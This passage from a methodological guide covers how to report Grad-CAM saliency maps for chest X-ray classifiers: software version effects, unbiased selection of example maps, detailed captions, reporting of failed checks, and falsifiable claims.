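| Pictures | The selection rule, the number of candidates and the number of blank maps | A few chosen successes can hide many failures |
| Checks | Every check, its settings and its result, including failures | A reader needs to know which alternative explanations remain |

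Chapagai and colleagues found that switching software versions can change a model's predictions. They trained their transformer with one version of the Keras library and analysed it with another, which rounds numbers at a different step. This changed 553 of 305,676 decisions and shifted one probability by 0.19. They therefore recalculated every decision and map with the same version, and published their code and trained weights.

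Their paper also has a fair rule for choosing its main illustration. It uses the correct "yes" decision whose enrichment was closest to the median, among those with a radiologist's box for comparison. Draelos and Carin show 72 randomly selected image-class pairs. Either rule prevents researchers from picking the most attractive map. An audit for errors should also include wrong predictions, because readers can't tell from correct ones alone whether the maps for errors look different.

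Much of the record fits in a caption. For the X-ray in Chapagai and colleagues' illustration, part of the caption could read: "This Grad-CAM map is for the mass or nodule logit of DenseNet-121 and uses the final 10×10 feature maps. Negative values were set to zero, and the map was enlarged to 320×320 pixels by bilinear interpolation. Colours run from the 1st to the 99.5th percentile. Randomizing the classifier reduced the mean correlation with the original maps to 0.03 over 200 X-rays."

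The record should also include unfavourable test results. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* reports a test on chest X-rays that keeps only the part of each image a heatmap ranks highest, then measures the network's prediction. Grad-CAM scored 0.594 and Grad-CAM++ scored 0.493, both below the 0.683 for a random mask. The paper advises caution with this measure, partly because its scores don't match how focused the maps look. A focused appearance is a poor reason to dismiss the test, but reporting both lets readers weigh them.

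Finally, the record should include the claim that the heatmap is meant to support, worded so that someone could prove it wrong. For example, "covering the tag lowers the disease score" is easier to test than "the network looks at the tag". The record should also give the number of X-rays on which the claim held.
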